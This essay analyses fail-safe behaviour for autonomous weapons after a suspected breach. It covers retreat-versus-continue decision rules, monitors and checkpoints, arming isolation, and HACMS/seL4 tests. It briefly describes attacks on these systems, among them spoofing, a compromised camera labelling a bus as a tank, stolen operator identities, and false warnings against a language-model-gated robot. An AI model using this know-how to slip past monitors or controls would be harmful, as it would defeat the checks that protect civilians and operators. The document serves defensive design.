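Stopping relies on the least data, since a machine needs no map to stand still. Exploring does badly on almost every criterion. Testers can fly a return route before the mission, but an exploring machine's route depends on what it comes across, so they would have to test the machine in a huge number of landscapes.

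Self-destruction is harder to specify than it looks. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, proposed 14 switching rules for lethal autonomous weapons but reported no tests of them. One rule disarms a weapon that can no longer move and another destroys it, so a robot with a broken track would trigger both. When his rules conflict, the weapon cancels any action that hasn't yet happened and waits for new sensor data. If someone captures the weapon, the rules disarm it when the captor is friendly or neutral and destroy it when the captor is hostile, so its software would have to tell a farmer from a soldier in civilian clothes.

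### A simple decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *V* the value of the mission, and *H* the average harm a breached weapon would cause if it continued. Retreating disarmed gives up *V*, and continuing risks *H*. Retreat is better if:

*p × H > V*, which is the same as *H ÷ V > 1 ÷ p*

In the earlier illustration, 95 of 1,094 alarms were real, or about 9%. At that rate, disarmed retreat is better if a breached weapon would do more than about 11.5 times (1,094 ÷ 95) as much harm as the mission is worth.

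Suppose that destroying a supply truck would save half a life on average, and that a breached drone would kill ten civilians on average. The ratio of lives lost to lives saved is 20, so the drone should retreat, even though the alarm is probably false. If the breached drone would kill four civilians on average, the ratio is 8 and the drone should continue.

The most important assumption is that the intruder can't prevent the retreat. If disarming and retreating work in only a fraction *q* of real breaches, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ (*p* × *q*):

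| Chance that the alarm is real | Retreat always works | Works in 90% of breaches | Works in 50% | Works in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11.5 | 12.8 | 23 | 115 |
| 49% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 21 |

A fallback that an intruder can always switch off gives no protection in a real breach, yet it still ends the mission after every false alarm. Designers may therefore do more good by spending money on enforcing the retreat than on choosing a better one.

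The rule also assumes that the retreat harms nobody, and that people can measure a military gain and civilian deaths on the same scale, which many would dispute. It counts the mission as lost even when the breach is real. If a breached weapon would have failed its mission anyway, retreating from a real breach loses nothing, and the threshold falls slightly, to 10.5.

The designer also has to decide where the weapon goes once it is disarmed. A reasonable second rule is to choose, from the movements the machine can physically carry out, the one that relies least on suspect data.

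### How the answer changes with the weapon

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so a disarmed return along a quiet corridor is usually its best option. The Department of Defense guide says operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission. Having several points makes it harder for an enemy to predict where the aircraft will go. But an intruder using the operator's controls could change them too, so at least one point should be fixed before launch and impossible to alter by radio. If the aircraft's position is in doubt, a short, disarmed search for a landmark makes sense before heading home. A small drone with rotors may do better to land.

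**A ground robot** should normally disarm and stop. To do this, it needs working brakes but doesn't need to know its position, and testers can measure its stopping distance in an afternoon. The main risks are that someone captures the robot or that it blocks the way. A robot on a railway crossing may have to move a few metres before stopping, and designers could allow that at walking pace.

A sea mine moored to the seabed cannot retreat. The guide mentions "sterilization" as a possible safe state, which for a mine would mean permanently losing the ability to explode. Sterilization is strongly preferable because a false alarm would waste only one mine, while a breached mine could sink a ferry.

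That changes if an enemy can sterilise every mine at once with a false signal sent through the water and sail through the gap. In that case, *V* is the value of the whole minefield. A designer could prevent this by making each mine respond only to evidence from inside itself, such as an opened casing or a failed memory check.

**A defensive gun protecting a ship** can require the opposite fallback. Defense One reported in 2015 that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with automatic modes that humans supervise. Suppose missiles are approaching a ship and the gun would save 80 of its crew on average. A breached gun might shoot down an airliner and kill 150 people. The ratio of those deaths to the lives saved is only 1.9, so the gun should keep firing.

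In peacetime, the chance of a missile attack in the next hour might be one in 10,000. The gun would then save an average of 0.008 lives in that hour. The ratio would be almost 19,000, so the gun should disarm immediately after the same alarm.

An intruder may have faked the missiles. The guide warns that a defensive system could fire at a false radar image unless its power has been isolated. The crew should therefore confirm the attack with a second source, such as another ship's radar. They can also cut the gun's power by hand.

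Physical limits also help. The guide recommends hard stops that prevent a weapon from pointing in forbidden directions, and a steel stop protects the ship's own deck whatever the software does. But it can't protect an airliner in the same part of the sky as a missile. Defense One suggests "human circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. A gun might fire at five targets and then wait for a crew member to renew its permission. That would limit the damage from a breached gun, but it could be fatal if six missiles were on their way and nobody renewed it in time.

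### Would jamming create a sanctuary?

The strongest objection to disarming is that an enemy who knows about it will jam constantly. Weapons that enter the jammed area will lose permission to attack, and everything inside it will be safe from them. The decision rule doesn't fully address this, because it treats the mission's value as an average. An enemy would jam when the mission mattered most, perhaps for the 20 minutes that an armoured column needs to cross a bridge.

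Oktenli raises this objection himself in his Modern War Institute article. He replies that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming and only lets the weapon attack on worse evidence. He also argues that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It could lose permission to attack but still navigate, sense, track a target, change position, relay data or go home. It might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need fresh outside confirmation for others.

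At the bridge, a drone without satellite navigation might be allowed to attack a tank that its camera and a thermal sensor both recognise, but not a truck, which could be civilian. It could also follow the column until the jamming ended. A jammer that transmits continuously is easier to locate, so the jamming might not protect the column for long.

The reply is weaker when people will die without the weapon. An armed drone might be flying over a platoon that the enemy will overrun in two minutes. Jamming has removed the drone's permission to attack and may also block its video, which would prevent it from relaying what it sees. If the drone needs five minutes to fly clear of the jamming, its remaining permissions are useless to the platoon.

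Only the exception for certain targets can help in time. It works reasonably well if the enemy has only jammed the link, because the approved target list is still intact. If an intruder may have rewritten the list, two sensors can confirm that an object is a tank, but not that anyone approved attacking it.

Planners could still decide beforehand that a drone protecting troops in immediate danger may keep attacking for a few minutes within a small area. Suppose continuing would save 10 soldiers on average, and a breached drone would kill 20 people. The ratio of deaths to lives saved is 2, so the decision rule favours continuing when 9% of alarms are real. The planners would knowingly accept some risk of a terrible mistake, and they should have to defend that choice before the mission.

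Designers can also shrink the sanctuary by not treating all interference as a breach:

- After a lost link, the weapon stops choosing new targets, but any target that a human has already selected stays valid until the approval expires.
- After a forged message fails its signature check, the weapon discards the message and carries on, because the check worked.
- After a sign that something on board has changed, such as a mission file that no longer matches its signed copy, the weapon disarms completely.

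An enemy would then have to break into the weapon, or convincingly fake a break-in, to disarm it completely, and both are much harder than transmitting noise.

### The nuclear "always/never" dilemma

Designers of nuclear weapons face a similar conflict, known as the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never explode otherwise. A lock makes unauthorised use less likely, but it also adds a way for an authorised launch to fail. The sanctuary objection concerns the "always" requirement, and the danger of an armed drone exploring after a breach the "never" requirement.

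An accidental nuclear explosion could kill hundreds of thousands of people, so strong locks are worth having even if they rarely prevent one. An autonomous weapon's *H* and *V* may be much closer together, as with the ship's gun, and then neither side of the dilemma is clearly better.

A nuclear weapon normally stays locked and under guard until someone sends a code. An autonomous weapon may be authorized at launch, so its lock has to close again in flight, at a moment the enemy may have chosen. Sending more weapons can make up for independent failures, but one jammer could disarm them all, so spare drones don't solve the sanctuary problem.

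### Enforcing the fallback, step by step

A fallback that runs on the compromised computer is only as reliable as that computer. The Department of Defense guide describes several protections that a designer could combine.

Under precept DSP-9, designers should keep safety-significant software physically and functionally separate from everything else. In the guide's example, a ground vehicle's stability checks run on a different processor from its navigation software. If the navigation software crashes or an intruder takes it over, the stability checks can still run.

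**2. A designer should add a simple monitor.** In run-time assurance, a small, thoroughly tested program watches a complex one and takes over when the complex program approaches a forbidden condition. The guide cites ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft. The standard describes a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions, which are simple controllers that always respond to the same inputs in the same way. The complex software can use machine learning, because its developers don't have to prove that it always behaves well.

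The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and banks at 30 degrees needs about 140 metres to turn away from a boundary. If its position estimate could be wrong by 30 metres, and it flies 28 metres between the monitor's once-a-second checks, the monitor should take over about 200 metres before the boundary. Because of spoofing, the monitor also needs its own way to check where the drone is.

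**3. Put checkpoints before dangerous decisions.** The guide coined the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which a human or a predictable program reviews what the complex software plans to do next. The term is broad enough to include run-time monitors. Before a drone switches from searching to attacking, for example, a checkpoint could ask four questions:

- Is the target type on the signed list?
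- Is the target inside the permitted area?
- Is the approval still valid?
- Are there no unresolved alarms?

Testers can check all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no answers and confirm that only one permits an attack, but they could not test every image that a recognition program might receive. The guide adds that a checkpoint can monitor whether the software is making decisions at a suitable pace and have alternative actions ready. If the planning software freezes, the checkpoint could start the retreat.

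**4. The main computer should not control the arming circuit.** Under precept DSP-4, AI and autonomous functions should not be able to subvert the safety features for arming. A weapon should also not arm early if any or all of its electrical safety features fail. With the separate power switch described earlier, the main computer could send a firing request but not supply the power. The monitor could turn the switch off at any time, and only a crew member or a verified message from the ground could turn it back on. The guide also recommends that each weapon respond only to arming and firing commands that contain its own identifier, so an order for one drone can't arm others.

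**5. Decide what the machine may still do.** A gate that rejects everything can itself be dangerous, for example if it freezes a robot arm that is pressing on someone's hand. In the AuthGuard-R design, Chepuri and Srivastava reject all ordinary actions after an invalid signature, an expired mission, out-of-date state information or an error in the checking software. They suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as:

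- stopping;
- releasing dangerous force;
- returning to a marked safe position;
- asking a human for help.

A separate policy sets narrow conditions for these actions. If the gate crashes, the robot's controller must never carry out the language model's unchecked proposals.

An armed drone's emergency actions might be to cut power to the firing circuit, fly level, follow the fixed retreat route and send a distress signal. None of these fires a weapon, but an attacker could still trigger them to waste the drone's time. The attacks Chepuri and Srivastava study include false warnings that keep a robot stopped or looping. The stored safe position also needs protection from changes.

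### How separation has held up under attack

The best public evidence comes from HACMS, a DARPA programme that rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a ten-metre helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that professional testers broke into the helicopter's original systems within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the testers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

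The helicopter's two main computers are a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera, and a flight computer, which flies the aircraft. The engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4, a small operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that the core's code matches its specification. seL4 keeps programs in separate partitions, which can exchange data only through approved channels. In the article's simplified quadcopter design, commands from the ground can reach the flight computer only through a component that checks their authenticity.

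DARPA's *HACMS* says the testers then had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The engineers gave the testers access to the partition that ran the camera, but they couldn't break out of it.

In February 2017, the programme repeated the attack during a flight in Arizona, with people on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks. In one, the attackers used rogue camera software to try to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into simulated restricted airspace. In the other, they used a virus on a USB device to try to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. The helicopter withstood both, although the attackers compromised some subsystems.

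The first attack resembles the one in the opening example, where someone may have moved a mission boundary. In the first attack, the malicious software was already on board, but it couldn't access the route.

The tests were demanding because the attackers had the source code and design documents. But the published accounts come from the agency that paid for the work and the teams that did it. In their final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the testers call the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". DARPA makes a stronger claim, that nobody has ever hacked the system. Gernot (2021) reported on seL4's own mailing list that DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference in August 2021 to attack the quadcopter, and that they failed too. The accounts describe attacks on flight control, not on weapons, so they support partitioned weapons only by analogy.

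Designers may be able to partition a system without rewriting all of its software. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports running its existing multi-drone mission software, unmodified, inside an seL4 partition. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. A designer might similarly put complex targeting software in one partition and the fallback in another.

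### What separation leaves exposed

Partitions can't stop jamming. Cofer and colleagues assumed that attackers could always jam the radio or flood it with messages, so they separately required the aircraft to carry out its "no-communication behavior" when the link fails. Partitioning can protect that behaviour from tampering, but the designer still has to choose it well.

False data can also pass through an approved channel. In the HACMS helicopter, an intruder in the camera partition could still send wrong data to the mission software, which checked the data before using it. Those checks may be enough when the camera only helps with navigation. If a weapon chooses targets by camera, an intruder could label a bus as a tank without leaving the partition. The checkpoint would approve the attack because the reported target type and the area are both permitted. A second sensor in a different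 partition or a human who looks at the image would make this harder.

The proofs also have gaps. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that they don't cover timing channels, which let one program learn about another from how long operations take. The argument for the security of the whole system was informal. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly, so they may not hold under the induced hardware faults described earlier. The helicopter's flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such a proof and relied on the mission computer to isolate it from the outside world.

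A stolen identity is the hardest problem. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft, because a military may have good reason to destroy its own drone. They say there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over that user's identity. A mission signed with the stolen identity could get through every partition and checkpoint. The arming circuit could still limit the damage if it required a second person's key or had a timer that no message could extend.
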